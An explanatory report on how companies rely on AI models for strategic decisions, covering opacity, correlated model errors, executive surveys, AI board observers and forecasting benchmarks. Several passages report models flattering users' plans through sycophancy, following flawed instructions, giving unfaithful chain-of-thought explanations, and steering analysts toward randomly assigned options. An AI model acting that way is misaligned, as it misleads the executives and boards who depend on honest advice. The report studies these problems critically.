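# Corporate reliance on AI for strategic decisions, and acting on recommendations that cannot be fully understood

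## Strategic decisions and the ways a recommendation can fail to be understood

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which markets to enter, which rivals to buy and where to put their money. The system an executive consults is usually a large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions in prose, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It can produce a recommendation in minutes, often with pages of reasons attached, and the people who act on it may be unable to find out what produced it. The usual name for that condition is opacity. Executives are aware of it: in the survey behind Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), 69% of nearly 500 senior executives named the difficulty of explaining AI-influenced decisions as a top concern, second only to legal and security risks. (Capgemini is a consultancy that sells help with such problems.)

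### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

A strategic decision, such as entering a market or buying a competitor, commits large resources, is hard to reverse and shapes a company's long-term direction. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, draw on a large management literature to distinguish strategic decisions from tactical and operational ones. Tactical decisions cover how to carry out a strategy over the next few months to about two years. Senior or middle managers make them, usually for one department. Operational decisions are the routine ones that supervisors make every day, mostly from the company's own numbers.

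Suppose a European coffee machine maker is considering entering Brazil. Whether to enter, and whether to do so by buying a local manufacturer, are strategic decisions. The launch price and the share of next year's output to send there are tactical decisions. Which warehouse fills this morning's orders is an operational decision.

How soon a mistake shows matters most for AI advice. A bad delivery route shows by the evening, and the company will plan hundreds more to compare it with. A bad launch price shows in a quarter or two. The company buys the manufacturer only once, may need five years to judge the purchase, and will never see how it would have done without it. Strategic decisions also depend heavily on outside and qualitative information, and often on what rivals do next, so nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. A company can therefore learn how far to trust a routing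 system by watching it, but it can't do the same with a system that recommends acquisitions.

### Three degrees of reliance

In the loosest form of reliance, the AI informs people, for example by summarising reports on Brazilian consumers, and they draw the conclusion. In a closer form, the AI recommends a decision for humans to approve, such as buying the manufacturer, and the board votes. In the closest form, the AI decides. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps and acts on other systems, might change the Brazilian prices overnight without a vote. Capgemini Research Institute uses a finer scale, from help with emails to autonomous decisions without supervision. Only 1% of the executives it surveyed thought AI could make certain strategic decisions autonomously within the next one to three years.

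That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that only makes recommendations can in effect make the decision. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who must act before the system can finish its task, from a human "on the loop", who watches it proceed and can step in. Neither position guarantees control, because the human may understand too little, react too slowly or accept the system's output out of habit. A board that approves every recommendation because of its source, without judging its content, has in effect delegated the decision, even if the minutes record it as the board's own.

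Wood and Rebera write mainly about the military, and one of their examples shows when having a human in the loop works. A camera system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The guard does not know why, but he looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the error there. He does not need the system's reasoning because he can check its answer against the footage. A board voting on Brazil has nothing similar to check, so it has to rely on the reasoning, and it matters whether anyone can understand it.

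### Five ways of not understanding a recommendation

Suppose the model recommends the purchase and a director says she does not understand why. She could mean several things, and the remedies differ.

She may mean that nobody knows how the model got from the question to the answer. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, which someone with enough skill and patience could work through, from systems that are opaque in principle, which no user or developer is in a position to understand. They put large language models in both groups. The models contain too many numerical connections for a person to go through, and many of those connections formed in training without a human overseeing what each stood for. More time does not help much, since the supplier may replace a model within months, before a full review could finish. The company cannot hire the expertise either,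 because at present nobody has it. Opacity in principle may not be permanent, since Wood and Rebera include cases where the relevant mathematics is merely not known yet.

Or she may doubt that the stated reasons are the real ones. Many models write out step-by-step text before they answer, known as visible reasoning or chain of thought. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, the text may cite growing Brazilian demand when the enthusiasm in the chief executive's question tipped the answer. Reading the text more slowly doesn't resolve the doubt, because the text itself is in question. Expertise helps indirectly. An analyst can judge whether the stated reasons are good, whatever produced the answer, and if they support the conclusion on their own, the company can act on them without relying on the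 model. Goldman (2001) calls this direct justification in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities. The listener accepts the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, so she doesn't need to trust the speaker. Strategic recommendations seldom allow this in full, because they depend heavily on how much weight to give each consideration, and people can rarely look up the right weighting.

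A third possibility is that the reasoning is faithful and complete but too long or too hard for the director to follow. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, admits to a "losing struggle with freshman calculus" and doubts that any amount of effort would let him check the evidence for relativity physics. This is the easiest of the five failures to fix. The director may never follow an eighty-page valuation, but the company can spend another month on it or hire a valuation specialist.

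The company may be unable to see the data behind a recommendation. Suppose the model gives a figure for the size of the Brazilian market for home espresso machines. If the figure came from a file the company supplied or a page the model cites, someone can look at the source in an afternoon. But if it came from the training data, the company normally has no copy, and the data would be too large to read through anyway.

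Finally, the supplier may withhold information it has, such as what data it used, what standing instructions it gave the model or whether it changed the model recently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this proprietary opacity and cites Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms, where the obstacle was the operators' choice to conceal rather than complexity. Studying the model cannot overcome this secrecy, but a contract clause or a law can, and a large customer is better placed to get such a clause than a small one. Disclosure would not solve the other problems, however. Even if a supplier published every number inside its model, the director would be no nearer to knowing why the model favoured the purchase.

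### The comparison with human experts

An executive might reply that none of this is new. Boards approve factories on an engineer's advice and sign contracts on a lawyer's, and few directors could redo the calculations or the legal research. Hardwig gives the strongest argument for this reply. He holds that a person can have good reason to believe something just by having good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons for it. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained, and none of whom could have run the experiment alone. If their result counts as knowledge, then knowledge does not require any one person to understand all of it. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) sets out a related complaint, that demands for full transparency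 hold AI to a higher standard than people. For example, a hiring committee may tell a candidate that the references were unconvincing without being asked to explain what happened in its members' brains.

The argument refutes the idea that a board may act only on what it can follow. But Hardwig's layman defers because he has reason to believe that the expert carried out a proper inquiry, so the board needs a comparable reason to trust the model. With human advisers, such reasons come from their track record, their liability, the rules of their profession, independent second opinions and what the client knows about their motives.

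Goldman thinks track record may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can later check claims that only experts could assess at the time. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. An AI adviser's record can be easier to test than a human's, because a company can run the same model on thousands of old questions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the argument that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion only lowers your accuracy. But acquisitions do not supply thousands of comparable questions with known answers. Each takes years to play out, and by then the supplier has probably replaced the model. Strategy consultants have thin records for the same reason, although a client can at least call the companies they advised on their last deal.

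Liability and professional rules give clients a reason to believe that an adviser did the work even when they cannot check it, because a lawyer or engineer who gives careless advice can be sued and lose the licence to practise. Neither threat applies to a model. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) classes AI tools as "cognitive artifacts", which help people think more reliably but have no expertise, judgment or responsibility. The claim about expertise is disputable, but the lack of responsibility is what matters to a board. The supplier does have assets, and what it owes for a bad recommendation depends on contract and law. Management consultants generally need no licence either, so on this point AI differs less from a consultant than from a lawyer.

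On second opinions there is actual measurement, and the reason independence matters is a piece of arithmetic that Goldman sets out. Let H be the claim that the Brazilian purchase will pay off, and suppose advisers X and Y both endorse it. X's endorsement multiplies the odds on H by the ratio of two probabilities: that X says yes if H is true, and that X says yes if H is false. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds again, by

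P(Y says yes | X says yes, H true) ÷ P(Y says yes | X says yes, H false).

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing, however good Y's own record. Suppose, for illustration, that the board initially gives a venture a 50% chance of success, and each adviser recommends 70% of good ventures and 30% of bad ones. One recommendation raises the probability of success to 70%, and a second, independent recommendation raises it to about 84%. But if Y repeats X's recommendation 95% of the time when the venture is good and 90% when it is bad, the second recommendation raises the probability only from 70% to about 71%.

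AI models resemble that second case more than one might expect, given that competing companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger overlap, 87%, on legal questions. In that study, a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was correct on 98.4% of them.

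Forecasts are closer to strategy than exam questions are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical among people. The comparison is rough, partly because the human figure comes from a different study. Spiro also defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and since all three models face the same outcome, their errors would correlate somewhat even if their forecasts were unrelated. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old by now. Human advisers are not fully independent either; Goldman points out that people in one field commonly take their views from the same few authorities. Still, a company that asks three chatbots the same strategic question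 should probably count their answers as only a little more than one opinion.

Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's view on the ground that the expert has a stake in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Executives routinely allow for this kind of bias, for instance when an investment banker earns a fee only if the deal closes. A model collects no fee, and Lange counts AI's freedom from social and economic pressures among its attractions, but models show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user or flatter the user's plan. Ozturk Birim and colleagues trace it to training on human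 ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. When the researchers gave four models flawed instructions from imaginary managers, some models pointed out the flaw and others went along with it. This bias is harder to allow for than the banker's, whose direction is known, because it depends on training that the customer has not seen and may favour whatever the chief executive already wanted.

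Lange proposes treating an AI system's output as one reason among others. The user defers to a system with an established advantage unless the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of systematic error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the output probably does not reflect. For the coffee-machine maker's delivery routes, the company can check all four exceptions and will often find that none applies. For the purchase in Brazil, two exceptions apply almost from the start, because nobody has validated the model on acquisitions of this kind and the directors know things about their firm that the prompt did not include.

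## How AI advice enters strategic decisions

AI advice usually enters a strategic decision long before anyone votes on it. An analyst asks a model for a market overview, or a strategy director asks it what could go wrong with a plan. The model's answers may then affect which options are in the proposal that reaches the board. How often this happens is hard to establish because surveys disagree and many executives don't disclose their use of AI.

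### From preparation to monitoring

Capgemini Research Institute divides an executive decision into six stages and suggests uses for AI in each: preparing, generating ideas, validating them, consulting colleagues, deciding and executing, and monitoring the result. This is a consultancy's view of how executives could use AI, but the real examples in its report fit the stages fairly well. Several come from focus groups with more than 50 board and committee chairs, which Harvard Business Review described in 2025, identifying participants only by first name.

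Business leaders currently use AI mainly for preparation and research. Alexander, who chairs two boards in Switzerland, uses ChatGPT to turn board papers into discussion questions and options before a meeting. Britt, a Danish director who sits on five boards, uses AI to find benchmarks and analyse management's presentations. In the institute's survey, only 29% of executives said AI's main role was to strengthen or challenge their strategic thinking, though they expected the share to reach 78% within three years.

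Some board chairs and executives already use AI for advice on strategic decisions. Juho, who chairs a private company in Finland, has used ChatGPT during board meetings to generate alternatives to management's proposals. Gerhard, an Austrian board chair, used a language model to plan scenarios for a strategic investment. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, drafts a strategy with his colleagues and then asks an AI to compare it with competitors' plans and give it a letter grade. Tracey Franklin, who runs both personnel and technology at the drug company Moderna, uses AI for advice on getting a decision through rather than on whether it is right. She has built personality profiles of the company's executive committee so that she can rehearse how the group might react to a recommendation.

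At the deciding stage of the institute's scheme, AI identifies the best option and executives make the final decision. AI then tracks progress and suggests corrections. Simon Rost, GE Healthcare's chief marketing officer, describes continuously reviewing decisions against live performance figures and changing them when needed.

So people check the AI's advice when they make the decision, but much of its influence comes earlier. Suppose the coffee machine maker's strategy team asks a model which countries to consider, and it lists Brazil, Mexico and Turkey. The board may study all three carefully and reject the model's top recommendation, but never discuss Indonesia or notice that it has deferred to AI on which countries to consider.

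### Why the surveys disagree

In a Capgemini Research Institute survey, 17% of executives said they actively used AI in strategic decisions, and 1% said they would simply follow its recommendation when it contradicted their own judgement. Other surveys suggest far heavier reliance. According to SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), 44% would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned to make. Confluent's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI* reports that 62% of British business leaders use AI to make most of their decisions. In IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), 64% of chief executives said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. Yet 80% of the chief executives in Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) said they actively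 question or challenge AI output.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capgemini Research Institute | 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives | August to September 2025 | Consulting, including on AI |
| SAP | 300 top executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | December 2024 | Business software and data management |
| Confluent | 200 UK owners, founders and top executives | Second half of 2025 | Software for streaming live data |
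| IBM Institute for Business Value | 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, 33 geographies | February to April 2026 | AI software and consulting |
| Dataiku | 900 chief executives in eight countries, at companies with revenue above $500 million | February to March 2026 | A platform for building and governing AI |

Much of the conflict between the surveys comes from differences in their questions. Capgemini Research Institute asked only about strategic decisions, and counted executives as active users (17%) only if they used AI at several stages as standard practice. Another 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, so the same survey can be cited for either 17% or 59% using AI. Confluent's 62% is about decisions in general, most of which are presumably small. Confluent's wording also varies. *Quick Thinking 2.0* reports that the same 62% use AI "to make their decisions", without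 mentioning a majority, and adds that 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. Using AI to make a decision could mean anything from looking up a figure to doing what the model recommends.

The 1% and the 44% are also compatible, because the Capgemini survey let executives choose among several responses to a contradiction. In that survey, 56% said they would work on the problem further with the AI, by sharing their reasoning or rerunning the analysis, and 43% said they would take it to their team or override the AI. An executive who works through a contradiction with the AI and then changes her mind would belong to the 56% in Capgemini's survey and the 44% in SAP's. Retellings also tend to omit that SAP's figure describes what executives think they would do. *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice* (Lazarus, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that 44% "defer to the technology's reasoning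 over their own insights". In the same article, Jared Coyle, SAP's AI chief for North America, said that most leaders keep a human in the loop for key strategic decisions.

SAP's numbers need care for other reasons. According to its press release, 74% of executives place more confidence in AI's advice than in advice from family and friends, but the infographic *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025) compares AI with colleagues and friends, and specifies business advice. The difference matters because trusting AI over the finance director on a pricing question is more remarkable than trusting it over a relative. The infographic also gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, but the usual margin for 300 interviews is about 5.7 points at percentages near 50%. A margin of 3.1 points would require roughly 1,000 interviews.

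IBM asked about comfort with "AI-generated input", which could be a summary of a market report. The IBM Institute for Business Value sees a shift in mindset since 2025, when 62% of chief executives called generative AI too risky for their core business functions, but it asked a different question that year. Its finding on operational decisions is more concrete. Chief executives estimated that AI already makes 25% of these decisions without human intervention, and expected the share to reach 48% by 2030. The examples are price updates, stock allocation and rerouted shipments, which are more like the coffee machine maker's deliveries than its purchase in Brazil.

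Dataiku's survey, conducted by the Harris Poll, appears to show the most caution. In it, 51% of chief executives require human approval for business-critical decisions, and a follow-up article by Dataiku reports that only 4% never ask for a justification of an AI-driven recommendation. The share who believed AI could develop a better strategic plan than an executive fell from 89% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. Dataiku takes this as a sign of growing realism, but some of the fall may reflect a change in who answered. The earlier edition polled 504 chief executives in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and the 2026 edition added Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

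All five sponsors sell AI, the data it runs on, or advice about it. SAP's release discusses executives' trust in AI, then promotes an SAP product that will supply AI with reliable data. Confluent reports that 91% of leaders would feel more confident in AI if it had real-time data, which is Confluent's business. These interests could bias the figures in either direction, so it would be a mistake to mark every figure down. A company that sells AI benefits from finding that executives rely on it, while one that sells AI governance benefits from finding that they distrust it. The surveys make it likely that a majority of top executives at large companies use AI somewhere in their strategic work, and that few would say they let it decide. They are a poor guide to how often AI changes the decision.

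### AI systems with a formal place

A few companies have given an AI system a formal role in their leadership. In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced that a system called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer, able to contribute to discussions but not vote. IHC assigned it to analyse data and assess risks (IHC, 2024). Aiden's first board meeting was that May, and IHC credited it with helping the board make well-informed decisions. By February 2025, it was also carrying out strategic tasks with the board and senior executives, according to IHC (2025).

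These are press releases, and IHC has an interest in its supplier's success. The technology came from G42, an AI company working with Microsoft, and Fortune (2024) reported that IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls the business empire to which both IHC and G42 belong. The appointment may have helped the board, but it was also good publicity for G42. In 2025 MGX, another investment company, introduced a voice-enabled board observer called Ain. According to Capgemini Research Institute, Ain draws on internal and external data to support investment decisions.

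Bill Ford, chief executive of the American investment firm General Atlantic, described the firm's AI system, Ada, in January 2025 as the sixth, non-voting member of a five-person investment committee. According to Axios' *AI "might be the biggest" tech cycle of his career* (2025), Ada has processed 45 years of the firm's investment history, including each deal's memos and outcome. Ada's conclusions match those of the human members 80 to 90% of the time, and Ford thinks it could have a vote within ten years.

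High agreement is weak evidence that Ada's advice is good. A system that has learned from the firm's own memos might agree with the committee because it has picked up the committee's habits, including the bad ones. The 10 to 20% of cases in which they disagree are the informative ones, but only once the firm knows how the investments did, and it can't easily find that out for deals it turned down.

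In July 2026 Ada still had no vote. Axios' *New VC job* (2026) found few firms that let AI make investment decisions. The exception was QuantumLight Capital, which leaves the final decision entirely to its system. The heads of another venture firm, B Capital, compared AI to a smart, eager intern and would not hand it such decisions.

### Undisclosed use and other people's papers

Directors know they are receiving AI advice when the system has a formal role, but they may often be unaware of it otherwise. Capgemini Research Institute cites an SAP study in which 54% of top executives admitted to hiding their use of AI. In Capgemini's own survey, among executives who preferred not to discuss their AI use publicly, 72% cited the reputational damage if an AI-influenced decision went wrong, and 57% worried about how clients, partners and the public would see it.

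Yet 94% of the chief executives in the Dataiku survey said they would be comfortable telling their board that AI had influenced a strategic decision. Part of the explanation is that a board is not the public, and part is that an executive can be comfortable with disclosure without having disclosed anything. Outsiders can seldom compare what an executive told the board with what he asked a chatbot, though a lawsuit involving the game publisher Krafton put a chief executive's use of ChatGPT into a court record.

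A board can be unaware of AI's role in the advice it receives even when nobody conceals it. Only 7% of the executives surveyed by Capgemini Research Institute actively used AI in all their group meetings, and another 23% used it in some. Richard Goff, the chief procurement officer of the insurance group Willis Towers Watson, told the institute that executives there use AI "individually or through our support teams", for example to prepare papers for senior committees, while in live meetings it is "not yet part of the conversation". The advice therefore arrives in the papers, and the people who write them may not have told anyone they used AI. In Dataiku's survey, 96% of chief executives believed that employees were using generative AI without approval.

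Suppose an analyst at the coffee machine maker asks a chatbot how fast the Brazilian market will grow and gets 9% a year, with two sentences of caveats. She puts the figure on a slide. Her manager removes the caveats to save space, and the finance department builds a valuation on the number. The directors then see the 9% as the finance department's figure, and the chief executive relies on the chatbot's estimate despite never having used a chatbot.

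A consultant's report can bring in AI advice by the same route, backed by the consultancy's reputation. This matters most when the board uses the report as a second opinion. If the consultants and the company's own analysts both asked a language model, their agreement may add little, since models make many of the same errors. A director who knew this could discount the second opinion, but she has no reason to if both papers look like the work of people. Companies also usually lack a system to catch the problem. Only a quarter of the organisations in the Capgemini survey had a process for validating, explaining and reviewing AI-informed output.

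### What people do with AI in practice

Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to remember or admit anything. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. As Anthropic (2026) explained that August, the researchers never read the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received the answers as categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in them.

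*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, bears most directly on delegation. It sorted 249,834 conversations by how much was at stake. Among those with a task to assess, 44% were "consequential", meaning that the task affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could be costly internally, and another 12% were high-stakes. Together these groups make up about 37% of all conversations, rather than the "over half" in Anthropic's summary, because 34% of conversations contained no actionable task. A task could also count as consequential with far less at stake than in a strategic decision. Business advice ranked second for stakes among nine areas, after legal and financial guidance, but the researchers describe most of it as planning that people could recover from if it went wrong.

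In 72% of the conversations, the human led and Claude assisted. People used its output unchanged less often as the stakes rose, from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest. But between the consequential and the high-stakes tier, the share of conversations in which users mainly reworked the output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues interpret this in one passage as people scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, and in another as a sign that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. The percentages fit either interpretation, since someone who asks for an explanation may be checking the advice or preparing to accept it.

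The study has two larger limitations. The conversations came from Claude's consumer plans, so they leave out executives who work through a company system. The classification was also only lightly tested. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations for each question. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the questions until the labels matched on all ten. Because they tuned the questions on those same conversations, the perfect match is little evidence of accuracy on new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions which worked on public conversations produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

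*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This resembles the line between strategy and tactics, and a board might like a similar division of labour. However, the analysis does not show where people got their ideas about what to do.

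People may not know how much they rely on AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) collected about 140,000 prompts from 52 volunteers and measured how far they handed subjective personal questions to AI. The participants were often unaware of how much they did this, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. The questions were about careers and relationships, and the volunteers were not a sample of executives. But if executives misjudge their own reliance in a similar way, a survey would produce wrong results even if it were perfectly worded and they answered honestly.

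An experiment can test whether advice changes people's choices by varying the advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports one in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers reasoned that such work often involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, and they randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, they can't have agreed so often just because the agent picked the better option.

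The analysts were making choices within a statistical task, not buying companies, so the 86% figure can't be applied directly to boardroom decisions. But it suggests why so few executives say they would follow an AI that contradicted them. The survey question assumes that the executive already has a view, while someone who works through a problem with an AI from the start may never form a separate view for the AI to contradict.

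## How good AI strategic advice is

If people who work through a problem with an AI tend to adopt its conclusion, the quality of their decisions depends on how good that conclusion is. Researchers can't easily measure this by testing models on past decisions. A model's training data probably includes which of two acquisitions from 2015 turned out better, so a correct answer may come from memory. A company that tests a model on its own well-publicised deals has the same problem.

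### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) made sure that no model could have memorised the answers by asking about outcomes that did not exist yet. The study used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps to fund proposed products. All 30 had launched after the training data of every model in the study ended. The researchers collected the forecasts from 31 October to 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still open, and put them in a public archive before the results came in.

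The forecasters read summaries of about 500 words, which described the product, the team and the risks but left out the project's name, the website and the money raised so far. For each pair of projects, they picked the one they expected to raise more. Thirty projects make 435 pairs, and each of 19 models judged every pair twice, once in each order. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won.

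Each of 346 managers recruited online judged three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without using AI.

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual place. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The last column of the table gives the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites as a share of the money raised by the actual top five.

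| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Most versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite scoring well on common benchmarks, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it forecasts.

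The result is impressive, but Gemini's lead over people is less certain than it looks in the table. Its lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also picked as the best of 19 models after the results were in, whereas a company has to choose its model beforehand. A second round on 26 new projects, without human forecasters, is somewhat reassuring because Gemini and the GPT-5 models again did well. However, the models' rankings in the two rounds were only moderately correlated (0.54).

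The managers were a fairly weak benchmark. They made about 1,040 judgements for 870 comparisons, so most comparisons rested on one person's opinion. Crowds usually forecast well because many people answer the same question and their errors cancel out, which could hardly happen here. The managers also couldn't meet the founders or try the product, as an investor might before committing money.

Forecasts got worse when the researchers combined the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's, with the correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.67. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company loses accuracy by adding human judgement as a final filter. But they merged two finished rankings by formula, which is different from a discussion in which the investor could point out something the model had missed.

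Csaszar and colleagues think the findings apply best to early screening, such as sorting a long list of possible acquisitions. Kickstarter results depend on how the public responds over a few weeks. The coffee machine maker's purchase in Brazil would also depend on how rivals respond and whether the company can run the business it buys, and the tournament tested neither.

### Choosing between conflicting advisers

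A chief executive also has to decide between colleagues who want different things. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng et al., 2026) tests this with CEO-Bench, in which a model plays the head of a company with several divisions and decides how much money to move between them. The model sees the company's finances, its earlier decisions and recommendations from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom has information the others lack. The test has 13 scenarios at seven invented companies, some of which return for a second or third round.

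Fixed rules score each plan on four points: whether it weighs the conflicting advice, whether the size of the shift suits the company's condition, whether it takes account of earlier decisions, and whether it obeys hard limits such as spending caps. The five models' average overall scores ranged from 64 to 74 out of 100. Of the 65 plans, 60 obeyed the hard limits. The most common fault was caution, with 21 plans moving too little money for the company's situation.

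In one scenario, a division's market is growing fast, but the company has only about eight months of cash left. The marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25% of the budget. The finance chief warns that a large shift could trigger a lender review, and the technology chief says the division can't absorb more than six percentage points without new infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku largely adopted the marketing chief's case, moved 21%, and scored 54. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85. Two models that moved 6 and 7% scored 61 and 68, because the scoring rules penalized shifts that small as too cautious.

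It is unclear whether the scoring rules are right. Gemma-4-27B moved 14% to the growing division, more than twice what the technology chief said it could absorb, and scored 82. Dai and colleagues criticized Haiku's plan partly for ignoring the same limit. They justify rewarding boldness by citing research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more capital between divisions created more value. This is a correlation, and companies with good opportunities may simply have more reason to move money. The scores therefore measure agreement with one reasonable view of good strategy and are not based on any real company's results.

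Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. This trade-off doesn't appear in their average scores, where Gemma and GPT-OSS had the two highest marks both for weighing advice and for choosing a shift of the right size.

CEO-Bench has no human comparison group, and each model attempted each scenario only once. The paper calls its models "frontier", but they were small or old for June 2026; one has only nine billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The benchmark is more useful as a list of mistakes to look for than as a measure of what the best models can do.

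### Forecasting with a model's help

Most executives use a model while they make up their own minds, rather than simply taking its answer. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. Its 348 participants had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos from two start-ups, listed the pros and cons of each, and picked the one they expected to do better. The start-up selling a water filter bottle succeeded, and the one selling a charging and storage product for power sockets failed. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o and limited some to three minutes per start-up.

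Without a time limit, 62% of people working alone picked the right start-up, compared with 66% of people using the chatbot. With a time limit, the figures were 54% and 65%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably, so the improvement under time pressure could be real.

Without a time limit, people who used the chatbot covered an average of 9.4 categories of consideration, compared with 4.1 for those working alone, out of a possible 20 across the two start-ups. The chatbot users went into less detail on each category, felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of the analysis. A director who received both sets of notes would probably find the AI-assisted ones more thorough, although the two groups chose about equally well.

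This result is consistent with the tournament's. Kanis and colleagues told the chatbot to supply pros and cons using only information from the videos, and left the prediction to the participants. In the tournament, the models made the predictions themselves. A model could forecast well and still be of little help to someone who uses it to add to a list of pros and cons. The experiment also used an older model and a single pair of start-ups, and another pair might have given a different result.

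### What newer models have changed

Studies from around 2024 mostly tested whether models could match people. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. The models' ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with venture capitalists' ratings. Csaszar and colleagues later pointed out that agreement between models and experts does not show whether either is right.

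Doshi and co-authors compared AI models' evaluations of 60 business models with those of human experts. According to Kanis and colleagues' summary, a single AI model could be unreliable and biased, but combining many evaluations helped. In a 2024 simulation of the American car industry by researchers at Cambridge's business school, GPT-4o beat human players on most measures. However, it performed badly during sudden shocks such as the pandemic, and the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students.

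The leading models of late 2025 forecast real outcomes better than the managers did, and probably better than the investors. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 models on a business-school exercise in which a battery company must balance profits from its existing product against investment in a new technology. They disguised the names so that models would not recognise the exercise, as their *BBB Benchmark* page explains. According to Csaszar and colleagues, the models also outperformed human decision-makers in this simulation, though its payoffs are fixed, unlike those in the real world.

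Companies can now use stronger models than any of these, and they may well forecast better. In the tournament, models that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to forecast better, though this pattern comes from only 19 models. Scores on a test of broad knowledge explained almost none of the differences in forecasting. Larger models did not always forecast better either, as the smallest Gemma model beat the largest.

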